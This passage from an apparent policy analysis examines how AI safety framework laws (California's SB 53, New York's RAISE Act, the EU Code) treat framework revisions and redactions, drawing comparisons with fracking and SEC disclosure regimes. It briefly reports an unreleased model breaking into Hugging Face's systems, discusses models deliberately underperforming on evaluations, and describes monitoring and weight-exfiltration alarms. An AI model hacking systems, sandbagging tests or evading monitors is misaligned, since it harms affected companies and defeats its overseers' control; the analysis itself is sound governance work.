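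If the RSP had been the legal framework, Anthropic would have had until 26 March to publish the new text and a justification. It published both a month early, so it would have complied with SB 53 while still replacing the stricter commitment with a looser one. The law can stop a company from abandoning a commitment "quietly", as Anthropic put it, but the company can still abandon it by publishing the change and a justification.

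Readers also had to work out for themselves exactly what had changed in version 3.0. Anthropic's list of versions links to a redline, a copy with the edits marked, for the small updates 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite might not have helped much, and SB 53 does not require one for the frameworks it makes companies publish. A list of the commitments the company had dropped or softened would have been more useful than a redline.

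### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out stricter rules for training and testing. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It also monitored all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, where previously it had monitored only some. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computation as running the monitored models.

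OpenAI attributed the changes to the incident and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the PF's Critical level for cyber capabilities. It promised to revise the PF accordingly. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the PF dated back to 2023, and OpenAI stressed that it was not simply reacting to the breach.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a voluntary policy, so SB 53 sets no deadline for revising it. The April 2025 version concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a different scale of harm from the state laws'. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to that version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further changes, including training frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety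 review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also announced these changes in a blog post.

The FGF, the legal framework, seems to have changed very little in the weeks after the August announcement. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a new link on the FGF's web page to an article about the incident and, on 10 September, a reformatted title and the removal of a loading indicator. The tracker follows the web page, so it could miss an edit to the PDF that contains the framework.

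If OpenAI did not change the FGF's text, the 30-day rule did not apply, however much the company's practices changed. A prosecutor could point to OpenAI's promise in the FGF to keep it "up to date with OpenAI's policies and procedures". OpenAI could reply that the FGF's description of isolated environments, restricted internet access and internal monitoring is still accurate. That is a fairly good answer, because the FGF describes these measures so generally. A vague framework can stay accurate through large changes in practice, so its developer rarely has to publish a justification.

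### The case for flexibility

These rules are loose partly because nobody yet knows how to write a framework that will last. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. It concludes that whether the rewrite does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors react.

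Anthropic's experience supports the argument for flexibility, at least in part. Its first policy required evaluations that would leave a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, but it found that its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. A law that froze the policy would have held Anthropic to a test it did not know how to run. The first policy also required evaluations every three months. After finishing one round three days late, Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Doubling the interval seems a large response to a three-day delay, and a published justification is useful for changes like this.

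A stricter law that let companies strengthen their frameworks freely but required permission to weaken them could be hard to apply, because many revisions do both. Version 3.0 of the RSP loosened the commitment to pause and added regular public reports, so an official would have had to decide whether it was weaker overall. A company may also need to change its rules within days, as OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows.

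A smaller reform would require a developer to publish any weaker commitment before acting on it. The developer could still revise its framework whenever it liked and tighten its safeguards immediately in an emergency. But it could no longer raise a threshold, release the model the next day and wait a month to explain the change.

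## Redacting trade secrets and security details

SB 53 allows a developer to redact text from its published framework on five grounds, as long as the redaction is necessary and the developer describes what it removed and why. The public may never read the redacted text. No state official automatically receives the full version either, so usually only the developer judges whether its redactions are justified.

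### The five grounds

Section 22757.12(f) permits redactions necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The rule also covers transparency reports, so it applies to smaller frontier developers too, although items such as the release date and list of languages contain little to redact.

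The California Legislature limited two of the grounds for redaction to "the frontier developer's" trade secrets and cybersecurity, so a developer cannot use them to protect a supplier's chip design or a customer's network. The developer might still be able to redact text for public safety if, for example, it described a flaw in a hospital's computers that could endanger patients.

Public safety is probably the broadest ground for redaction, because almost any detail about how a model could hurt people might help someone who wants to hurt them. National security overlaps with it. A company that tests its model against classified information would probably cite both national security and the federal laws that restrict disclosure.

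The ground allowing redactions for legal compliance does not mention contracts or foreign law. A company cannot redact a passage solely because it promised a business partner confidentiality, or because the text is embarrassing or might encourage a lawsuit.

### What "necessary" means

SB 53 does not define when a redaction is "necessary". A strict court would ask whether the company could have protected the same interest by removing less, while a lenient one might accept any reasonable precaution. The strict reading has some support in the act, which requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its main purpose is transparency. On that reading, if only one number in a table were sensitive, a company could black out that number but not the whole table.

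SB 53's requirement that redactions be "necessary" is a weaker limit for trade secrets than it appears. Publishing a secret destroys it, so redacting it is always necessary to protect it, however much the public would gain from reading it. SB 53 does not require weighing the company's interest against the public's. The requirement matters more for cybersecurity and public safety, because some details would help an attacker a great deal and others hardly at all.

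### The notice and the five-year rule

A developer that redacts a passage must describe the "character and justification of the redaction" in the published document. "Character" presumably means the kind of information removed, and "justification" means the ground for removing it and why that ground applies. The label "Redacted for security" gives a ground but almost no information about the missing text.

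The developer has to give this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The exception is sensible because a candid notice can reveal the secret. If a company removes a paragraph about an unfixed weakness in its network, thieves could learn from an accurate notice that the weakness exists. The company might instead write that it has removed details of its internal security, but readers cannot tell whether the notice had to be that vague or a lawyer was being cautious.

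A false notice would be risky because the act bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an honest mistake about whether something is a trade secret would probably not violate it.

The developer must also keep the removed information for five years. The act does not specify when the five years begin, but the date of publication is the natural choice. On that reading, a company that published a redacted framework on 1 January 2026 would have to keep the removed passages until 1 January 2031, even if it had since replaced the framework.

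### New York's exchange and Europe's removals

New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), repeats California's five grounds for redaction, notice requirement and five-year period almost word for word.

The original RAISE text allowed redactions to protect employee or customer privacy, which is no longer a ground. It allowed redactions for public safety only where the developer could reasonably predict the risk. It did not list cybersecurity or national security as separate grounds, though a developer could have redacted much of the same material under public safety or laws on controlled information.

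The developer had to send its redacted protocol to the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. If either asked, it had to show them the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. It also had to keep the full text for as long as it deployed the model and for five years afterward. For a model released in March 2027 and withdrawn in March 2031, it would have had to keep the text until March 2036.

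New York's original text did not require a public notice of redactions. The revised text requires a public description of what was redacted, but no longer gives officials an express right to see the redacted material. A law could require both the public description and official access.

In Europe, a signatory that publishes a summary of its framework may remove details to avoid undermining its safeguards or to protect "sensitive commercial information". Samwald and colleagues do not define that phrase, but it is probably broader than "trade secrets". For example, a signatory's forecast of when it will reach the next risk tier might reveal its launch plans, and the signatory could leave the forecast out without proving that the date was legally a trade secret. It doesn't have to mark or explain the omission. This is less of a problem than it would be in California because the AI Office receives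 the complete framework.

### The legal elements of a trade secret

SB 53 does not define a trade secret, and New York dropped its definition when it amended the RAISE Act. A California court would probably borrow the definition in section 3426.1 of the state's Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025). The definition covers information such as a formula, program, method or process, and has two elements:

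- the information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is not generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it;
- its owner makes efforts to keep it secret that are reasonable under the circumstances.

A trade secret's value has to come from its secrecy. A safety test might cost $2 million to develop and still not be a trade secret if competitors would gain nothing by learning about it. A company could lose customers if people found out that its safeguards were weak, but avoiding that loss is probably not the right kind of value, since nobody else could profit by using the information.

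The second element depends on how the company handles the information. A design that only 20 engineers can open, all under confidentiality agreements, would probably qualify. If one of them has explained it at a public conference with the company's approval, the company can no longer claim it is secret.

The original RAISE text defined trade secrets slightly more strictly than California does, excluding information that others could readily ascertain by proper means. California's definition omits those words. If a competitor could rebuild a set of test questions from published papers in a week, the questions probably would not have qualified as a trade secret under the original RAISE text, but they might still qualify in California.

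### Five lines of an imaginary framework

The imaginary developer that runs the trial with 100 biology graduates might include these lines in its framework:

> A model crosses our biological capability threshold if graduates using it plan the production of a biological agent much better than graduates using only the internet. "Much better" means at least 10 more correct steps out of 40, on average. An outside tester, Northgate Biosecurity, runs the trial. A separate classifier model, trained on 400,000 invented conversations, scores each answer for risk and blocks any answer scoring above 0.82. Two employees must approve each transfer of model weights, and an alarm sounds if more than 50 gigabytes leave the servers in a day.

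The company would struggle to justify removing the capability threshold. Competitors would gain little from reading it, and an attacker would gain nothing. Thresholds are also among the ten items a framework must address. If the sentence named particular biological agents, public safety might justify removing the names, but not the rest.

Redacting the pass mark is also hard to justify. The company has a good reason to withhold the list of 40 steps, which could be dangerous, but the number 10 is useless to an attacker without the list. The best argument for secrecy is that a future model might learn the pass mark from its training data and deliberately score just below it, which the Code treats as a form of deception. But the company can keep its framework out of its own training data and add a canary string, a distinctive marker that lets developers find and exclude a document. If those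 precautions work, the company doesn't need to remove the number. Removing it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The classifier's design has the strongest claim to be a trade secret. It could save a competitor months of work, so it has economic value as long as it stays secret. Public safety is another reason to redact it, because someone who knows the classifier's training data can look for requests it is likely to miss. The company could still disclose that it uses a classifier and how often expert attackers get past it.

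A developer should redact only part of the line on weight security. Requiring two people to approve a transfer is an ordinary precaution, and a thief would gain little by learning about it. But a thief who knew the alarm's limit could avoid setting it off by copying 49 gigabytes a day. At that rate, copying a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each (2,000 gigabytes), would take 41 days. The cybersecurity ground for redaction therefore covers the number but probably not the existence of an alarm.

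If the company has written down the outside tester's name, it usually can't redact it. The name is unlikely to be a trade secret, and a confidentiality clause in the tester's contract is not a federal or state law. The company could redact the name if the tester's staff worked with dangerous pathogens and had received threats, or if the tester was an intelligence agency whose involvement was classified.

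| Line | Text the company could try to remove | Ground | How the notice might read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The names of any agents | Public safety | "We removed the names of two biological agents because they could help someone choose a weapon." |
| Pass mark | The number 10 | Public safety, but the case is weak | "We removed a test score because a future model could learn it and underperform deliberately." |
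| Classifier | The training data and the cut-off score | Trade secrets; public safety | "We removed details of how we built our classifier, which competitors could copy and attackers could use to find gaps." |
| Weight security | The 50-gigabyte limit | The developer's cybersecurity | "We removed the level at which an alarm detects data transfers, because a thief could stay below it." |
| Outside tester | The name, if there is a specific danger | Public safety or national security | "We removed the name of a testing organisation whose staff have received threats." |

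These notices are only a sentence each, so they would take little work to write. They would also let critics object to particular redactions. For instance, an expert could reply to the notice on the pass mark by pointing out that the company can exclude the document from training.

### Who can check a redaction

Readers can assess the notice but not the missing text. In California, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and SB 53 does not expressly entitle that office to demand the unredacted framework. The Attorney General could sue, arguing that a framework with unnecessary redactions is not a "compliant document", and then seek the missing text as evidence. SB 53 also preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so the office may be able to use its general investigative powers. In either case, it would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

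An employee might provide that reason. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General that the company has broken the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. For example, a safety researcher could reveal that a supposed trade secret had appeared in a conference paper. The lawyers who chose the redactions may not have the same protection, because managing those risks is not their job, though the act leaves other whistleblower laws in place.

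California's Office of Emergency Services regularly receives summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, but these do not replace the full framework. They cover risk assessments and need not include any text redacted from the framework. The redaction rule applies only to documents that developers publish, so developers, who write the summaries themselves, can leave out details without explaining why.

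Internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. The Office of Emergency Services must also limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The Legislature explained that releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The AI law expressly allows state officials to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but it has no such provision for internal-use summaries.

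New York is more open to sharing the summaries within government. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lets the office that implements the RAISE Act send them to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. The summaries remain exempt from public-records requests.

Neither state's new public-records exemption mentions frameworks. A company that volunteered its unredacted framework to an official would need another exemption to keep the text from the public, which gives a cautious company a reason not to volunteer it. New York's office could gain access by requiring developers to submit their frameworks, but the act does not specify whether it could demand the unredacted versions. The office would also need to settle whether those versions would stay confidential.

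The AI Office has far better access. Besides the framework, it receives a Model Report for each model, with no redactions except those required by national security laws that bind the signatory. It can also request detailed descriptions of the model's design, tests and safeguards, which the signatory must keep for at least ten years after putting the model on the market. Article 78 of the EU AI Act governs the confidentiality of all this information.

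| | EU AI Office | California officials | New York officials from 2027 | New York officials under the original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unredacted framework | Within five business days | No express right | No express right; the office may consider requiring frameworks to be sent | On request |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | No separate summary | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months or on an agreed schedule | None |
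| Public notice of redactions | None | Yes | Yes | None |
| How long the company keeps the information | At least ten years for the model's technical documentation | Five years | Five years | While the model is deployed, plus five years |

The Code makes an exception for national security laws in its rule on Model Reports but not in its rule on frameworks. An American signatory with classified material in its framework could therefore face conflicting duties. The simplest solution would be to keep that material in a separate document.

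An independent reviewer could check redactions without making the redacted information public. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who also sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10373* in May 2026. It would create third-party verification of compliance with the state's rules. In Illinois, auditors will begin work in 2028 and will presumably need to read a developer's redacted commitments to judge whether the developer has followed them.

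### Redactions in published documents

The frameworks that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 contain no marked redactions. The clearest examples of redactions are in reports that Anthropic wrote about particular models and safeguards under its voluntary policy.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) opens with a notice that it is a redacted version. Anthropic explains that the internal version has more detail on sensitive content, such as proprietary information, information that could help "threat actors", and analyses it was still refining.

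The notice predates SB 53 becoming law, but it is a useful test of what the act would now accept in a document it covers. A company could redact information that helps attackers on grounds of public safety or cybersecurity, and proprietary information if it meets the definition of a trade secret. Preliminary analysis is not a listed ground, so the company would need to show that another ground applied. The notice also covers the whole report, so readers cannot match a reason to a missing passage. SB 53 doesn't expressly require a separate notice for each redaction, but a general notice gives readers much less to evaluate.

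Anthropic has let the evaluator METR read text redacted from the public versions of some of its later reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR says it received both redacted and unredacted drafts of that report, which assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR also received the unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

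METR (2026) read the redacted passages and, in the full text of its Opus 4.6 review, assessed the general scope of the redactions, how material they were, and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. It also considered whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. SB 53 has no such balancing test, so a redaction could comply with the law even if a reviewer using METR's criteria thought the public's need to know was greater.

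Redactions can be quite limited. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of the report under review. Besides these passages, METR had seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Without that additional material, it would have had a much weaker basis for judging whether the report was accurate.

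A good redaction notice can be short. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers have to trust him on that, but they know what kind of evidence is missing.

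Anthropic's voluntary policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances. According to GovAI, version 3.0 required it if a model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic considered its report "significantly redacted". Anthropic therefore decided whether its own redactions were extensive enough to need a review. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewer. This makes the review process somewhat more independent, but it applies to Risk Reports, not to the framework that SB 53 requires.

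### Leaving details out instead of redacting them

These safeguards apply only to text that a company has written and then removed. A company that writes in general terms has nothing to remove, so it does not have to give notice of redactions or keep the removed text.

The imaginary developer could replace its line on the classifier with "We use appropriate technical safeguards to prevent harmful outputs." The public would learn less from this than from a redacted version, which would at least disclose that a classifier existed and that the company had withheld its design. But the vague version would be safer for the company, because there would be no redaction to challenge, the Attorney General would have less to enforce, and the company would not have to keep the original wording for five years. The company could also omit the outside tester's name without showing that any ground for redaction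 applied, because SB 53 does not require a framework to name testers.

Staff still need precise instructions to run a classifier or guard a server, so the details will usually exist in an internal manual. A prosecutor might argue that the manual is the real framework. SB 53 requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which suggests the published document should be the one its staff follow. If they follow the manual instead, the public document could be a redacted version of the manual that lacks the required notices.

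The company could reply that the act only requires it to describe how it "approaches" each item. A description can be much shorter than the procedure itself, and publishing every internal instruction would be excessive. This is probably the better reading for ordinary working documents, but it is less convincing if the manual contains the company's capability thresholds and the public framework only promises to have some.

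OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as a full framework in California but only as a summary in Europe, which raises a similar question. A prosecutor could call the details missing from the summary unmarked redactions. OpenAI could answer that it wrote the documents for different laws, and that California requires it to publish only the one written for SB 53. The act does not address developers that show a fuller framework only to a foreign regulator.

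The original RAISE text offered a partial remedy for misleading omissions by prohibiting developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in or regarding the documents the act required. A company that left out an important limitation of its safeguards might have broken that rule even if every sentence it published was true. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mention only false or misleading statements. A half-truth can still be misleading under that wording, but a prosecutor would need to identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

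New York's current requirement to describe "in detail" how a company handles each item may do more to discourage vague drafting. To protect its classifier design, a company there would be wiser to describe the classifier and redact the sensitive parts than to promise "appropriate technical safeguards". More redactions in a New York framework could therefore be a good sign, because they would show that the company had included details specific enough to redact.

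## How trade secret exemptions have worked in other disclosure laws

Companies have used trade secret exemptions heavily where nobody checks their claims. Researchers have measured this in two American disclosure systems: a public registry of the chemicals that oil and gas companies pump underground, and the contracts that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator.

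### Fracturing chemicals in the FracFocus registry

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, means pumping water, sand and chemicals into a well at a pressure that cracks the rock and releases oil or gas. In 2011, a nonprofit of groundwater experts and a commission of oil-producing states launched the FracFocus registry for companies to voluntarily publish the chemicals they used at each well. States then began to require disclosure. *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) reported that 28 states did so, and that 23 of them directed companies to FracFocus. A company files one form for each fracturing job, and in most states it can withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret.

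EPA's *Analysis of Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Data from the FracFocus Chemical Disclosure Registry* (2015) drew on more than 39,000 forms. For jobs between January 2011 and February 2013, companies withheld 11% of ingredient records, but more than 70% of forms had at least one ingredient withheld. A typical form lists 14 additives, so if each had an independent 11% chance of being withheld, about 80% of forms (1 − 0.89¹⁴) would be missing at least one. The share of incomplete forms matters to people who live near a well because even a single withheld chemical may be toxic.

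Konschnik and Dayalu analysed 96,449 forms that companies submitted between March 2011 and April 2015. Inside Climate News reported in *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* that companies withheld 16.5% of records on forms filed from 2013 onwards. Konschnik told Harvard Law School that the researchers had expected more complete forms once the law required them. The early volunteers may have been unusually open companies, and the new laws may have brought in reluctant ones, which would raise the average withholding rate even if no company changed its habits. Withholding rates also appeared to be the same whatever a state's law required.

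Konschnik and Dayalu found that companies that listed products and chemicals separately withheld about a quarter as much as those using the traditional form. The traditional form lists each product with its ingredients, so competitors can see what the product contains. *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) gives the example of a Halliburton product that stops pipes corroding and contains isopropanol and methanol, among other chemicals. Under the alternative, called the systems approach, the company lists its products in one place and the chemicals from all the products used in the well in another. Readers learn which chemicals went underground but not which product they came from. Baker Hughes, a large supplier, said this made it "possible to disclose 100 percent of the chemical ingredients" without revealing its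 formulas, according to Trellis.

However, very few companies used separate lists at that point, and all of them had chosen to. In 2016 FracFocus made the layout its default, which allowed a better test. Trickey and colleagues examined 108,137 forms and counted how many withheld at least one ingredient. In the first full quarter after the change, 76% of forms with separate lists withheld an ingredient, compared with 93% of traditional forms. By the last quarter of 2018, the figures were 88% and 85%, so forms with separate lists were no longer less likely to withhold ingredients.

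The share of forms with a secrecy claim counts a form with one secret the same as a form with dozens, so it could miss a partial improvement. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2023) shows some sign of one. The share rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022, but the number of secret records per job, leaving aside sand and similar materials, fell from about 5.4 (149,141 records across 27,662 jobs) to 3.4 (43,595 records across 12,797 jobs). Companies appear to have hidden fewer things on each form, though this is uncertain because a single record can cover several chemicals.

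| Study | Period | What it counted | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | January 2011 to February 2013 | Ingredient records | 11% |
| EPA | January 2011 to February 2013 | Forms with at least one secret | More than 70% |
| Konschnik and Dayalu | 2013 to April 2015 | Ingredient records | 16.5% |
| Trickey and colleagues | 2016 to 2018, newest version of the form | Forms with at least one secret | 85% |
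| Underhill and colleagues | 2014 | Forms with at least one secret | 79.3% |
| Underhill and colleagues | 2022 | Forms with at least one secret | 87.5% |

The rows do not form a single trend because the studies counted withholding differently. Trickey and colleagues, for example, counted mistyped chemical numbers as withheld, while Underhill and colleagues counted only explicit claims of secrecy.

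California is the main exception. Its companies made secrecy claims on 8 of 2,253 forms between 2014 and 2022. Underhill and colleagues attribute all eight to offshore jobs or jobs that began just before a new state law stopped companies from withholding chemical identities. Companies must also report every ingredient to the state, even one they claim as a trade secret, and the state's own registry accepts only separate lists.

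California changed several things at once, so its record cannot prove which of them worked. But a comparison with Virginia suggests that separate lists alone were unlikely to have been enough. In the data of Trickey and colleagues, those were the only two states where every form on the newest version used separate lists. Companies withheld an ingredient on 49% of Virginia's forms and on none of California's 370. Separate lists remove a good reason for secrecy, but companies that still have the right to claim it may keep doing so out of habit or caution. The company filing the form may not know what it is withholding, because the supplier usually makes the claim.

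### Redacted contracts in securities filings

Listed companies in the United States must file their important contracts with the SEC, which publishes them. Companies can redact terms such as prices, specifications and deadlines. Until 2019 a company had to ask the SEC for permission first and include an unredacted copy. If the SEC refused, the company had to refile the contract without the redactions, according to the law firm Troutman.

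Investors seem to treat redactions as a warning. *Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) found that when a company redacted a contract, fewer of its shares changed hands and the gap between their buying and selling prices widened, specifically the part that protects traders against dealing with someone better informed. Companies were more likely to redact if they faced strong competition or were losing money, and less likely when issuing long-term debt, perhaps because lenders would charge them more if they redacted.

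The cost of redacting is clearest when a company first sells shares to the public. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) summarises research by Boone, Floros and Johnson on 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011. About 40% of them redacted at least one important contract. Companies usually sell their shares slightly too cheaply, so the price rises on the first day of trading. The average rise was about 21%, and it was about seven percentage points higher for companies that redacted than for comparable companies that did not. A company selling $100 million of shares would therefore have given up roughly $7 million more to its new investors if it redacted.

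Those companies then grew faster and earned more than others in their industries for three years, which suggests that many had secrets worth protecting. But the average can hide a minority with worse motives. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022) describes research by Bao, Kim and Su that looked for this minority. They grouped companies by how heavily investors were betting against the shares, beyond the normally expected level. Requests to redact tended to precede good results when those bets were low, but poor results and a greater risk of a share price crash when they were high. The researchers concluded that some managers redact contracts to conceal bad news.

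Since April 2019, companies have been able to redact material contracts without first applying to the SEC. They must mark each gap with brackets, put a notice on the contract and flag it in the index, according to the law firm KMK Law. At first, the redacted terms had to be both immaterial (unimportant to a reasonable investor) and likely to cause competitive harm if published. The SEC later replaced the second condition with a requirement that the company customarily and actually keep such information private, according to Troutman's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts*.

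*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) compared filings before and after the 2019 rule and found that companies redacted more often once they no longer needed permission. Some of that increase could be innocent, since companies with real but minor secrets may previously have decided that applying was too much trouble. But insider trading was already greater after redacted contracts than after unredacted ones, and the difference grew under the new rule. This suggests that some companies redacted material terms, which the rule forbids, because insiders should gain little from knowing immaterial ones.

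### Applying the results to AI frameworks

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act let the developer decide what to redact, as the SEC has let companies do since 2019. But an American company may not redact a contract term that is material to investors. The two AI laws have no such limit, so a large frontier developer can redact even the most important sentence in its framework if one of the permitted grounds applies. A similar limit would prevent a developer from redacting, for instance, the result that would stop a release.

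Requiring approval in advance would be practical for frameworks because there are only a few large frontier developers and each needs one document. But it would not catch everything. Bao, Kim and Su found signs of concealed bad news in requests that companies had sent to the SEC for approval. An official reviewing a framework would also have to judge whether a classifier's design is really unusual or whether a published test score could help an attacker, which is harder than reviewing a price in a supply contract.

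The AI laws require more explanation than most fracking laws, because a developer has to describe and justify its redactions in public, but no official has to decide whether the justification is good enough. Wyoming officials approved fracking companies' secrecy claims, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that drillers and regulators had to show why they were withholding information, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Wyoming Supreme Court Doubts 'Trade Secret' Loophole on Fracking Disclosure* (2014). The court sent the case back for findings on each claim, as Midpage notes. Secrecy claims remained common in the public registry, though. In Underhill and colleagues' data, 78% of Wyoming's forms from 2014 to 2022 had one.

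Residents could bring that case because the state held the information. *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws*, a 2013 Harvard report, found that where a company had reported only to FracFocus, a property owner could not ask the state for fuller answers or challenge a trade secret claim, because public records laws did not cover the registry. California's AI law creates much the same difficulty, because the state holds no copy of the full framework that anyone could request. California has given its oil regulator a right to see secret fracking ingredients, but it has not expressly given any official a right to see the secret parts of a safety framework. The EU Code is closer to California's fracking law on this point, because the AI Office receives the full text.

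Legislators could also borrow the idea of separate lists. The imaginary developer in the previous section has a classifier that a competitor might want to copy. The developer could publish its capability threshold, its pass mark and the share of expert attacks that get past the classifier in one part of the framework, and put the classifier's design in another. Readers could then judge the protection without learning how to build it. Virginia's figures suggest that this layout would achieve little if the developer could still redact the first part, so the law would need to list the facts a developer must always publish.

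### Where the comparison fails

Fracking and contract disclosures cover specific facts, such as the chemicals in a well or the price in a contract, so researchers can count what companies redact. A safety framework describes a process, and a developer can leave out details without redacting anything by writing in general terms. Counting redactions, as the fracking studies do, would miss these omissions, and would find no redactions in OpenAI's and Google's 2026 frameworks.

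California's near-total ban on secret ingredients would not suit a whole framework either, because public safety can be a reason to keep parts of a framework secret. For example, publishing the threshold at which an alarm detects stolen model weights would help a thief. In fracking, public safety is almost always a reason for disclosure. Publishing the name of a corrosion inhibitor may reduce its maker's sales, but it hardly helps anyone poison a water supply.

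The securities studies depend on investors who lose money if they misjudge a redaction, and who demand a lower share price in return for that risk. Most people whom a dangerous model could harm cannot respond this way. Companies going public can also show good faith. Boone found that insiders at companies that redacted sold their own shares more slowly, which may have reassured investors that the contracts contained no bad news. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is to let an outsider read the redacted text, as Anthropic has done with METR.

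In Boone's data, the extra volatility in the shares of companies that redacted contracts had disappeared by the fourth year, as investors saw the results. But a redacted AI safeguard may go untested for much longer, and the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent could be the first public evidence that it was inadequate.

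## Whether a government may compel this publication

A developer that objects to publishing its framework, even with redactions, could ask an American court to strike down the law that requires publication. It could argue that the law takes its property, forces it to speak, or intrudes on federal powers. It could also raise these arguments in its defence if a state sued it, as California sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents in November 2026, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on these arguments against SB 53 or the RAISE Act by the start of December 2026, but courts have decided several similar cases. All three arguments come from American constitutional law, so they do not affect the EU Code.

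### Trade secrets as property

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the federal Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and a later law allowed the agency to disclose much of that data.

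The outcome depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted then could be a taking. After the law changed in 1978, companies knew that the agency might publish their data, so Monsanto could no longer reasonably expect secrecy. It also got permission to sell its pesticides in exchange for the data.

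SB 53 resembles the law after 1978 in one respect, because developers know the rules before they write their frameworks. But a developer needs no permit to sell an AI model in California, so it is less clear what the state gives in return. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to reveal the ingredients of each brand. The court rejected the state's argument that the companies gave up their secrets in exchange for access to its market. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court also refused to treat selling raisins as a special government benefit, though it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. California would presumably argue that frontier models are more like the pesticides.

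SB 53 will probably never force a developer to disclose trade secrets, because it lets developers redact them. A developer that can redact its classifier design, and need not reveal it in the notice explaining the redaction, keeps its trade secret. Even if a developer brought a successful claim, a court would normally award compensation rather than strike down the law.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. If a company challenges a publication requirement, its chances depend heavily on which of three tests the court applies.

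| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information in a commercial setting | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, without an undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and goes little further than it needs to |
| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

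The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe him no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to disclose this, because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about its own services.

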